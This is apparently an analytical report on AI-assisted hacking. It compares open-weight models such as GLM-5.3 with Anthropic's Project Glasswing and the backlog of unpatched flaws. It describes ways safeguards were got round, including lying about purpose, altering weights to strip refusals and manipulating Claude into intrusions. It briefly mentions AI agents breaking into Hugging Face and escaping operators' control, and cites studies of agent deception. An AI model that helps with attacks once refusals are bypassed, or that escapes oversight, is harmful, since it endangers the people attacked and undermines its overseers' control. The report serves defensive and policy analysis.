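Losing monitoring may matter as much as losing refusals. A company that catches a hacker using its service can ban the account, study what happened and warn the victims. Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that someone running GLM-5.2 on his own machines operates with "zero visibility to any provider or defender" (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*).

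Later improvements to safeguards matter because no developer gets them right the first time. After hackers used Claude in an espionage campaign in 2025, Anthropic expanded its detection and built better classifiers, which applied to everyone who used the service. If a developer finds a similar weakness in an open-weight model, it can publish a corrected version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

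### How the safeguards performed in tests

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with attacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known ways of getting round refusals and kept the one that worked best. The model still refused most requests, and the workaround often made its answers less detailed.

But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, the model refused none of them, even though it had up to 300 turns per task in which to stop. The tasks included no stated malicious purpose, and the model's refusals apparently depended on what the user claimed to want, which an attacker has no reason to state honestly.

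Security teams attack their own systems to test them, and a model that refused all exploit work couldn't help them do it. GLM-5.2's willingness to help is therefore partly a sensible choice, because it serves honest users. A company running a closed service can ask customers to prove they are a security team, but a downloaded model can't verify that claim.

CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so its results exclude any screening on Z.ai's service. It tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, with classifiers switched on. The comparison is therefore unfair as a judgement of Z.ai's training, but it is realistic for an attacker choosing between downloading a model and using a monitored account.

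GLM-5.2 did better at resisting attacks on its own users. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read, and no publicly known attack of this kind made it follow them. This resistance is useful to a hospital that runs the model, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using the model to attack the hospital.

Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that, within about a week of GLM-5.2's release in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests, because CAISI stated the purpose of its requests, while some of the hackers hid theirs.

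When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the simulated network. The institutes published this result four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The model therefore attempted attacks before anyone outside the company could alter it.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, but Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks in its simulated attacks, according to The Straits Times. When Anthropic's researchers made a directly malicious request, the model refused. It complied in 64% of attempts when they misrepresented the purpose of the request, and in 92% when they used a more technical method. When they altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals, it complied every time, Kumari reports.

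ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026) points out that these percentages come from different conditions and do not mean that every attempt to misuse the model succeeds. The 64% figure is the most relevant to an attacker with little technical skill, while the rate for one who can run an altered copy of the model is closer to the 100% figure.

Anthropic found that altering the weights took about 2,200 hours of computing on AI chips and cost around $4,400. The model's refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3% and 2% on two standard sets of harmful requests, and it fell to 12% on a third set. The altered model did as well as the original on scientific tests and scored only a few percent lower on some cyber tests.

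Only the first person to alter a model has to pay that $4,400, because once an altered copy is published, anyone else can download it for free. Such copies are common on Hugging Face, and Tom's Hardware says their makers mostly intend them for simulated attacks by security testers.

Anthropic reports that Claude, with its safeguards on, did not carry out the harmful tasks under the same conditions. The company was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but CAISI and Irregular also found that Z.ai's models would help with attacks. The comparison includes no altered version of Claude to match the altered GLM-5.3, because outsiders do not have Claude's weights.

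### The release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held the weights back for about two weeks of security checks and gave launch partners early access. Baptista and Chen reported that it planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Z.ai also described systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, in addition to the model's trained refusals. Ordinary subscribers to its coding service could use the model less than a week after the announcement, according to CafeF's *AI Trung Quốc tự học được cách hack* (2026).

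Z.ai pointed to the 2,436 vulnerabilities in its ledger to support its case that open-source maintainers and small security teams need such models too. The flaws include some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects, and some are about 40 years old. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious they are. Axios reported that more than 1,000 were of critical or high severity, while IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) described 1,097 as medium to high. Both accounts rely on Z.ai's own classification.

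By about 20 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of these flaws, or 2% of the total. It was keeping the rest secret while the projects worked on repairs, which is normal practice and protects users. But secrecy works best if attackers cannot find the flaws themselves, and Z.ai was about to release a model that could help them do so.

On 17 August, before the weights came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI was an awkward source for the warning because it competes with Z.ai and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. DeepLearning.AI, which reported his remarks, suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, since Kimi K3 had never achieved full code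 execution on ExploitBench. Anthropic's later tests weakened that argument, because GLM-5.3 built complete exploits.

Z.ai published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while the checks on GLM-5.3 were still under way. It used the MIT licence, which puts almost no conditions on use. Flash later produced the $20.40 exploit in Anthropic's test, so Z.ai's safety delay did not cover a model that could already turn known flaws into a working attack.

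Z.ai published the full model's weights on 28 August, and altered versions with weaker refusals appeared within days. The model's page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and linked to 37 compressed versions made for smaller machines. The same user can download a model many times, so probably far fewer people run it.

GLM-5.3's licence is stricter than Flash's. It requires companies that host the model for customers and have revenue above a threshold to undergo a security review by Z.ai. Those hosts could also screen requests and ban users, so an attacker who rents access from them might face some safeguards that a downloaded copy lacks. The review requirement doesn't cover smaller hosts or private servers.

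GLM-5.3 is too large for most people's computers. Its 753 billion parameters take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. The German site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.3*, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum, which implies heavy compression, to little more than two bits per parameter. But attackers can rent servers. Anthropic's figures for altering the weights imply a price of about $2 per chip per hour, so a server with eight chips would cost roughly $16 an hour, which wouldn't deter a ransomware gang.

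Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners a short head start, but it did little to make the published model safer against determined attackers. The screening and monitoring stayed on Z.ai's servers, and people began removing the trained refusals within days. The delay may matter more as a precedent, because a company that has accepted a two-week delay may accept a longer one for a more dangerous model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that the delay showed that Chinese practices for managing the risks of open weights were becoming more sophisticated.

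### What attackers have done with open models

In mid-August, the Israeli security company Dream described what it called the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days in early July, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-agent intrusion but did not say who was behind it.

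The attack is weaker evidence against open-weight models than it first appears, because Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. They built their tool from two open-source agent frameworks, which are programs that give a model instructions and let it use other software. These frameworks can direct closed models just as well as open ones. The attack also happened before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The model had some safeguards, which the attackers got past by lying about their purpose.

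There is better evidence that attackers have used DeepSeek. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to help study targets and write malware and exploit code. TeamT5's chief analyst said DeepSeek had "very low cyber guardrails". Other changes, such as new orders from the state, could explain some of the increase. Like Dream, TeamT5 sells security services.

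The release of an open-weight model probably changes less for state hackers than for small criminal groups, because state hackers were already working on a large scale without AI. Taiwan's security agency counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024, and 2.63 million in 2025. In August, the US Justice Department seized the domains of a scanning platform that a Chinese contractor group had used in operations going back to May 2018.

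Criminals could already get AI help, for example by buying stolen access to commercial models or buying specially made malicious ones. An analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that GLM-5.2 would let criminals build their own tools instead. Ransomware depends on an underground economy in which different people sell network access, software and payment services. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most of this economy back, and that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. On this view, an open model could do great harm even if it were much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

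That had not happened by late June. Baker told Axios that much of the AI-made malware and many of the AI-made exploits researchers had seen in real attacks were not very good. He said criminals wanted to use AI on a massive scale but lacked the skill.

### Misuse of closed models

The most detailed records of AI misuse concern Claude, whose weights have never been public. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a suspected state-sponsored group manipulated the model into carrying out intrusions with little human oversight. The operators still had to verify the results Claude reported, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

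By the following September, hackers of every type Anthropic had investigated were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from an African government agency.

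Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude to speed up their break-ins. One affiliate took about three hours to get from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Another used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and copying data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

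Both groups got past the controls that a closed service is supposed to provide, at least for a while. The criminals also stole companies' access keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This traffic would have appeared to the AI provider to come from a legitimate customer, so identity checks are of limited use against attackers who can steal the keys of customers who have passed them.

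These operations did not depend mainly on new exploits. The Russian group usually got in through phishing, which tricks people into giving access, and the criminals often used stolen passwords and keys. Anthropic concluded that AI's effect on the whole course of an attack was a more pronounced risk than its ability to produce exploits at scale. That weakens the case for focusing on exploits when judging how dangerous a model is. It also means defenders who use a strong model only to patch software will remain exposed to much of what attackers already do with AI.

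In the recorded cases, attackers have mostly used models less capable than the leading developers' best. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and all the cyber cases in its report involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The hackers TeamT5 reported on used DeepSeek's models, which trailed Z.ai's. Safeguards on the strongest models may have kept attackers away, or the attackers may not have needed anything better. The evidence from Fable is limited because the model was available for only part of the period Anthropic studied.

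Because its models were closed, Anthropic could still see the attacks, interrupt them and share what it had learned with the authorities, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. Lee complains that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal uses of their products. This criticism is fair for copies that run on a company's own servers, but the company may have nothing to report about downloaded copies.

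### Why GLM-5.3's misuse would be hard to see

As of early October 2026, there was no publicly known case of investigators tracing a real attack to GLM-5.3. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a case is to become public.

Let q be the probability that, if attackers were using the model, investigators would have identified it and said so by now. If investigators never blame the wrong model, the lack of such a report multiplies the odds of misuse by 1 − q. An initial estimate of 50% would therefore fall to 17% if q is 80%, but only to 47% if q is 10%.

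For GLM-5.3, q is probably low. Dream examined the Taiwan attack closely but could not name the model. The first reports of that attack came about six weeks after it happened, and by 7 October the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for only 40 days. Anthropic's September report included operations that the company had stopped as early as the previous December, even though it could search its own records.

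The small number of confirmed attacks with open models therefore doesn't show that attackers prefer closed ones, since Anthropic can count abuses of Claude but nobody can count abuses of models run on private servers. Evidence about models that act without orders is also incomplete. Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception and rule-breaking by agents based on Chinese models, but no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as OpenAI's agents had. Most users of these models don't have to investigate or publish such an incident.

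The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against very large effects than against smaller attacks. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals in several countries at once, the damage would have been obvious even if nobody could identify the model. No such event had become public by early October. But attackers need time to build tools around a new model, and 40 days may not have been enough. Better evidence about smaller attacks could come from servers that police seize from hackers, which might hold the model's weights, or from companies that host the model for paying customers.

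## How much can defenders achieve before others catch up?

Claude models have found flaws much faster than people can repair them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). A head start therefore helps only to the extent that defenders can repair flaws and install the patches before it ends.

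### From discovery to an installed patch

When a model reports a flaw, someone still has to reproduce it, decide whether an attacker could use it and judge how serious it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that in May Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview. After hours of checking, one low-severity vulnerability was left.

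The finder then tells the software's maintainers in private. Anthropic says that, by convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maintainers are quicker. As of late May, patches for the high- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found had taken two weeks on average. That average probably understates how long patching takes, because it covers only flaws that already had a patch, and maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported.

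Finally, users have to install the patch. CyberScoop reports on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations and the flaws that attackers were already using. In 2025, the median time to patch such a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, and organisations fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The median organisation had 16 of them to patch, up from 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Organisations have good reason to patch these flaws first, so they probably take longer to patch others.

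| Step | Time | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | About a day | Anthropic's session with GLM-5.3 on a browser engine |
| Verification | Hours of expert work | Stenberg's check of five findings |
| Private disclosure | Up to 90 days | The industry's convention |
| Writing a patch | Two weeks | Average for serious flaws patched by late May |
| Installation | 43 days | Median for flaws already under attack |

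If nobody had to wait, a flaw could go from report to installed patch in about two months (14 days to fix it and 43 to install the patch), well within even the shortest estimates of the lag. If the maintainers needed the full 90 days, it would take 133 days, slightly longer than the 129 days between the appearance of Mythos Preview and that of GLM-5.3.

Most candidate flaws wait months to be checked or reported. Anthropic had 23,019 candidates in May. By November, outside reviewers had checked 6,376 findings in total, and another 3,225 had gone straight to maintainers. So more than 13,000 of the May candidates had gone over five months without anyone checking or reporting them. Many may be harmless, but nobody can tell which ones without checking them.

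### What Glasswing produced

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

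Anthropic has not said how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws anyone had independently confirmed, how many the partners had fixed, or how many of those fixes users had installed. At the launch in April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and on the fixed vulnerabilities it could disclose. Its updates of 22 May and 2 June gave no total for the partners' fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". Partners have a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but a count of the fixes would not help an attacker.

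Outsiders can follow the open-source part of the programme more closely. By late May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. If the unassessed findings were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would deserve that rating.

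The table covers flaws of every severity. It compares the November dashboard with the first one, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
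| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week, and the maintainers released about 23 patches a week. At that rate they would need almost four years to patch everything they had already received. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial and Anthropic may not notice every patch. But the number of unpatched reports tripled in just over five months.

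The security company VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick found that this figure differs from the 629 because the two count different things. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while the 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so 217 is probably too low. Even the higher figure is under 2% of the candidates.

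VulnCheck's doubts about how serious the flaws are have better support. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers, who know how people use their software, rated 51.3% that way. The partners' total of 10,000 serious flaws could therefore fall considerably on review, although Anthropic does not say how each partner judged severity.

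### Where the queue forms

Companies that repair their own code patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's explanation is that a company can assign its own engineers, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers who must coordinate with the outsider who found the flaw.

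Those volunteers were already busy. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, was receiving about 70 security reports and enquiries a month by August, up from about nine. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

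In October, Anthropic offered to send more vulnerability reports to open-source projects that want them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a free scanner that uses the company's strongest models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that the findings go straight to maintainers without human review. The findings no longer wait for reviewers, but maintainers have to check them themselves. Anthropic says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

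The quality of the unreviewed reports seems to vary widely. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner, across 48 projects, and judged only one invalid. But *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that when curl joined the programme, its maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The scanner had rated 44 of them as low severity. VulnCheck reports that by 9 November curl had rejected 19 of the 34 it had published, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet decided on nine. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, which may explain why they saw so few errors. Maintainers have to spend time on every report before they know whether it is valid.

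Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, checks each finding and attaches evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and about 80% now have a fix, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. KIberblick is describing its own product, and those projects may have been easier to work with. But an engineer at OpenSSL's corporate arm made the same point about Anthropic's best reports, telling Help Net Security that a working exploit lets an engineer verify the flaw right away.

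Anthropic's early spending favoured finding vulnerabilities over fixing them. At the launch it committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for work that includes patching. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "credits are not maintainers", since a project can use them only if it already has people to review the results. Models can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this, but someone still has to check that each patch fixes the vulnerability without breaking the software for its users.

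### Equipment that nobody patches

Some systems never get patched because nobody is responsible for patching them. A manufacturer stops supporting an old router, or the only volunteer behind a small program loses interest. A model may find a flaw in an afternoon, but there is no maintainer to write a patch and no update service to deliver it. Flaws can also persist in components that a manufacturer built into a device years ago. The component's maintainers may fix the flaw quickly, but the device stays vulnerable unless its manufacturer sends out an update.

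Owners of supported software can also be stuck on an old version. A company may run a ten-year-old library because its other programs would fail with the new version, and the official patch may work only on the new version. IBM and Red Hat sell a service called Lightwell, in which they rewrite each fix for the version the customer still uses. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the two companies have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. They have not said which libraries or how severe the flaws were, so outsiders cannot tell how much danger this removed.

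Owners of equipment that has no patches have to replace it, disconnect it from the internet or put protection around it. The US government has issued a directive to reduce the risk from unsupported devices at the edge of networks, such as old firewalls and routers. Anthropic recommends measures that work whether or not a particular patch arrives, including stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and logs that help staff notice an intruder. None of these measures requires a Mythos-level model, and they also help against the phishing and stolen passwords that many AI-assisted attackers still rely on.

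### How much exposure the work removes

Exposure can be measured as the share of dangerous flaws that attackers could still use. Defenders remove a flaw from that share only if they find it, fix it and install the fix, so

share of exposure removed = found × fixed × installed.

The inputs below are invented.

| Found | Fixed | Installed | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 21% |
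| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 31.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Raising fixing to 0.9 helps more than raising discovery to 0.9, because fixing started lower. A stronger model mainly improves discovery. If the other two factors stay the same, even finding every flaw would remove only 35% of the exposure.

The measured figures are lower than the invented ones. Maintainers have patched 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported, and the organisations Verizon studied fully fixed 26% of the flaws they most needed to fix. Multiplying these suggests that about 3% of flaws would be fixed on users' systems, even if Anthropic's models had found and reported every flaw. This is only a rough estimate, because the two percentages come from different software and different users. It also counts every flaw equally, so it understates the reduction in danger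 if maintainers patch the worst flaws first.

### Would attackers find the same flaws?

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. The first factor in the formula should therefore be the share of the flaws attackers would find that defenders have also found. If software contains a huge number of flaws and each searcher finds different ones, defenders can fix thousands and still prevent few attacks.

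Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people found the same vulnerability before AI. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying vulnerabilities within a year, and a vulnerability stayed undisclosed for almost seven years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15 to 20% were discovered independently by at least two parties within a year.

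The studies counted different things. RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public, so it missed any that other groups kept secret. Herr and his colleagues studied popular software that many people were searching for flaws at once. On either estimate, most of the flaws that defenders fixed in a given year would not have been found by attackers that year. If those rates still held, the case for rushing to find and fix flaws would be fairly weak.

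AI has probably raised the overlap between the flaws different people find, because they now search the same code with the same few tools. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that people who searched its kernel with identical AI tools kept sending in duplicate reports, and he called the private mailing list that receives them "almost entirely unmanageable". Stenberg thinks that if Anthropic had not sent curl its 45 findings, others would probably have found and reported them. When Anthropic's ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, Garrity found 18 in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

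VulnCheck also cites the ledger's 1,670 duplicates, mistakenly, as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates show that Claude models repeatedly find the same flaws, which is some evidence of overlap between similar models, but they don't show what a rival's model would find.

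Different models seem to find partly different flaws. Drew Dennison, whose company Semgrep makes tools for finding flaws, advised defenders in SC Media to run more than one model because the search "rewards diversity". In Semgrep's tests, the instructions and software around a model changed the results more than the choice of model did. An attacker with GLM-5.3 and an unusual set-up might therefore find flaws that Glasswing's partners missed.

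Running two models on the same code would directly measure how much their findings overlap. If Mythos Preview found 100 flaws and GLM-5.3 found 60, with 30 in common, defenders who had fixed everything Mythos Preview found would have removed half of the flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 could use. The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. In this example, GLM-5.3 found 30 of Mythos Preview's 100, and if it finds 30% of all flaws, its 60 imply a total of about 200. The true total would probably be higher, because similar models tend to find and miss the same flaws. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for these two models, although it would be a better measure of the value of a head start than another count of findings.

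Exploitation figures are a poor measure of what defenders have achieved. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. By November they had used two of the 442 credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes the low rate as a sign that companies exaggerated the danger, and he may be right. But successful defence would also produce a low rate. The list consists of flaws that somebody reported to the maintainers, often in time to fix them, and can't include flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

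### How a patch helps attackers

Once a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new, and the change usually reveals the mistake. Specialists can do this even when the company releases only the finished program and not its source code. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that software could automate much of this work. They produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from the patches, some within minutes.

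AI lets people with less skill work out an exploit from a fix. GLM-5.3 had the fixes to work from when it built its exploits for Chrome's engine and for Firefox. Every fix from Glasswing therefore gives attackers a clue they would not otherwise have had, and puts users who install it late in more danger than before.

Verizon claims that AI is shrinking the time defenders have "from months to mere hours", but Garrity's data show a smaller drop. Among flaws that attackers were first seen using in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 200 newly published flaws came under attack within 31 days. That number had not yet risen much from earlier years, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. Still, those 200 flaws came under attack before the median organisation in Verizon's study would have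 finished patching. In 23% of cases, exploitation began on or before the day of publication, so even fast patching could not have prevented the first attacks.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. It tells organisations to identify these flaws by considering whether attackers are already using them, whether an attack could run automatically, how much damage it would do and whether the system is reachable from the internet. This is more realistic than patching every flaw that quickly, and it fits the evidence that attackers use only one or two flaws in every hundred.

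Keeping a fix quiet is difficult in open-source projects because anyone can read the changes. Lightwell's customers can get some fixes before they become public, but everyone else has to wait for the public version, which attackers can study as soon as it appears. Some projects also receive so many reports of flaws that they now handle fewer of them privately. Since 26 October, for example, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which saves its maintainers work but lets attackers read about those flaws before there is a patch.

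### Who gains in the long run

Anthropic hopes that defenders will gain a lasting advantage. It wrote of a "durable advantage" in April and a "permanent" one in June. Software developers can use a model to check new code before they release it, when attackers have not yet seen it. They can also have models rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which rule out whole classes of common flaws. If the number of old flaws is finite and new code contains few, attackers will eventually run out of flaws to exploit.

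The usual reply is that defenders have to close every opening, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a company has ten flaws in its systems, any of which would let an attacker in, and a 90% chance of closing each one. Its chance of closing all ten is only 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). By this reasoning, even very good patching leaves most companies open to a determined intruder.

But many serious attacks need several flaws in sequence, as when Mythos Preview took control of a Linux machine, and defenders can block a larger share of these attacks than the share of flaws they close. If an attack needs three particular flaws and defenders have closed 21% of all flaws, all three remain open only 49% of the time. Attackers can sometimes substitute another flaw, so the real benefit is smaller. An intruder who gets in also has to avoid detection at every later step, which gives defenders more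 chances to stop the attack.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software vulnerabilities, growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so almost everything the attacker finds is still unfixed. If they both search thoroughly, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds.

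The argument depends heavily on defenders repairing the flaws they find. As a simple case, suppose attackers and defenders each independently find a share *a* of all flaws, and defenders write and install fixes for a share *f* of those they find. Attackers then know about and can still use a share a(1 − fa) of all flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if f = 1 | Usable by attackers if f = 0.35 |
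|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 41% |
| 90% | 9% | 62% |

If defenders repair everything they find, the danger rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expected, but at the 35% repair rate from the first invented example (0.5 × 0.7), it only rises. The peak comes at *a* = 1/(2*f*), and *a* can't exceed 1, so the danger begins to fall only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. Below that rate, attackers keep gaining as everyone's models improve.

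The value of a head start depends on repairs in the same way. Suppose early access lets defenders find 90% of flaws instead of 50%, while attackers still find 50%. If defenders repair every flaw they find, the share of all flaws that attackers can use falls from 25% to 5%. If defenders repair only 35% of the flaws they find, it falls from 41% to 34%. These figures assume that the two sides search independently. Defenders do better if both sides' models tend to find the same flaws, but even with perfect overlap, a 35% repair rate would leave attackers able to use 65% of the flaws they find.

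Later work also points to the importance of installing patches quickly. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used mathematical models of vulnerability discovery, exploitation and patching. It found that better discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that automatic exploit-writing was more useful to attackers than automatic patch-writing was to defenders. Getting patches installed faster could matter more than either.

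In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security), Schneier argues that defenders currently have an advantage because it is easier for a model to find a flaw for someone to fix than to find and exploit one. He expects this advantage to shrink as stronger models become public. GLM-5.3's progress at building exploits suggests that the advantage was already shrinking by August. If so, defenders' best opportunity was in the months when models could find flaws well but few attackers had a model that could exploit them. During those months, most of the findings were waiting for someone to check them.

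The long-run outcome also depends on how many new flaws people add to software. AI tools help developers write more code, and some of it will contain mistakes that today's models miss. If Stamos's pessimistic view is right, each stronger model will also reveal new kinds of flaw in old code. For defenders to gain the permanent advantage Anthropic describes, developers must check new code with models at least as good as the attackers', and users must install fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. Large software companies can probably do both, but early access to a model won't enable a hospital with unsupported equipment to do either.

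## Who should get the strongest models early, and what does restricting them cost?

A model that finds flaws is most useful to an organisation that can fix them and deliver the fix to many users. Anthropic's first choices for Project Glasswing fit that description. Anthropic estimates that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, users without access to Mythos benefit too. But limiting the programme to such organisations leaves everyone else to defend themselves with weaker tools. Admitting more organisations would help, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal and more chances to join under a false name.

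### How the access schemes work

Glasswing began by invitation, and the eleven partners that Anthropic named in April 2026 included Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia. S&P Global reports that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group. Once partners have used up their free credits, Anthropic charges them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. A job with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens therefore costs $375, so for most companies the staff who check the findings will cost more than the model.

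In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received the model. Anthropic said at the time that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools; its roughly 200 partners were at most 0.1% of that number.

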